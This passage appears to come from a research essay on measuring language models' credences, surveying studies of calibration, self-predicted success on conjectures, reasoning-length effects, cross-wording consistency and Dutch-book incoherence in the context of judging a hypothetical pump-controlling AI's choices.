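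If the agent may have different values, the condition for delegating everything is stricter. Learning the agent's beliefs and goals would have to lead the principal to share the agent's preferences between actions. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, which is a strong assumption for a language model because its stated credences can change with the wording of the question.

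### How well language models predict their own success

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it expected to settle with a probability of at least 50%. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. They excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. The results for the other 87 were:

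| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solved problems, but it solved only 9. Its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. It was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Letting the model choose the problems probably made it look more overconfident, because it would tend to choose those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

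These credences are about whether the model will succeed, not whether the conjectures are true. A mathematician can be 99% sure of a conjecture and think there is a 5% chance of proving it. The pump AI needs a credence that the conjecture is true to choose a controller, and a credence that it can prove the conjecture to decide whether to run its prover. If an attempt costs 30% of what a solution is worth, it looks worthwhile at a 62% chance of success but loses money at 10%. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction between a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question and its confidence afterward that a particular answer is right.

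### What more reasoning changes

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 settings, and credited this to habits such as trying alternatives and checking answers. But *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that answers reached through longer reasoning tended to be less accurate and to have lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Hard questions take longer, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning reduced accuracy or confidence.

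Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoided this problem by following the same attempts over time. They interrupted small reasoning models at regular intervals on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, and made them answer. Accuracy among unfinished attempts fell after about 2,000 tokens, but only because attempts on the easier problems had already finished. Attempts that were still going improved between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, by 8.5 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

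They also inserted a one-sentence false hint into the smaller model's reasoning at 90 points where it already had the correct answer. The hint said that the model had made an error and that the answer was some wrong number. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right in 32.2% of cases and gave the hint's wrong number in 64.4%. When they let it continue reasoning, it was right in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the hint.

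These are success rates, not stated credences, but they raise a problem for ascribing beliefs. An assessor who demands an answer just after the hint will usually conclude that the model believes the planted number, while one who waits will usually conclude that it believes the correct one. The credence standard needs a rule for which of these counts when the model acts. If the model acts at once, the immediate answer seems the better guide to that action, but the later answer is better evidence of what the model could easily have worked out.

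### One credence or several?

If a model has a single credence in a statement, different ways of asking for it should give consistent answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this on seven frontier models. Each question came with records, such as a machine's inspection log. In separate conversations, Potash asked a model for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. The probability of the event should equal the average of its probabilities given each cause, weighted by the probabilities of the causes.

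Some versions stated every probability in the records, so the right answer could be calculated and any uncertainty about it was logical uncertainty. On the simpler of these versions, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent. Over all the question types, the average gap between the two routes was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The probabilities of a statement and its negation also added up to 1 in almost every case. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) treats this last property as a requirement for reading a model's reports as states that don't depend on wording.

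Other models did worse, mainly when the evidence was verbal or the event depended on several linked claims. Longer reasoning didn't explain the difference. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, and rewording a question changed the gap by about the same amount for both. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's scattered around some other value. Two papers disagree about what such answers represent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the answers to separate prompts as separate estimates of quantities in one probability space. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability.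 GLM's results fit the first view fairly well, since an assessor could average over many wordings to estimate an underlying credence. Averaging would not remove Gemini's inconsistencies.

Larger inconsistencies appear when the test covers more events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of overlapping ranges of stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning at those odds. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Such mistakes are logical, because no fact about the stock market could make the three probabilities consistent. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' forecasts were about equally accurate. Irrelevant details in the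 prompt could increase the profit tenfold.

Models also make elementary mistakes about negation in formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a model denying that "not B" and "not not B" are complementary, although the second is the negation of the first. Models' judgments were often inconsistent from one task to another.

An assessor of the pump AI would want to ask a frontier model for its credence in an unproved mathematical statement, its negation and several equivalent statements, and to repeat the questions as the model reasons for longer. None of the experiments above does quite this. For the most consistent models, on questions like Potash's, the existing results support attributing a single credence to within a couple of percentage points, but they don't support doing so for language models in general.

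An assessor can sometimes judge the AI's choice without settling on a single credence. If every reasonable way of asking gives a credence in φ between 0.85 and 0.93, the AI should install Y whichever answer is right. If the answers range from 0.60 to 0.97, the credence standard does not settle the choice until someone decides which answer counts as the AI's belief. Even a much smaller spread can matter. The persistent gaps in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers were typically 0.35 in log-odds, and a gap of that size would move a credence of 0.95 to 0.93 or 0.964. X would then be worth about 30 or 64, so either controller could be the aligned choice.
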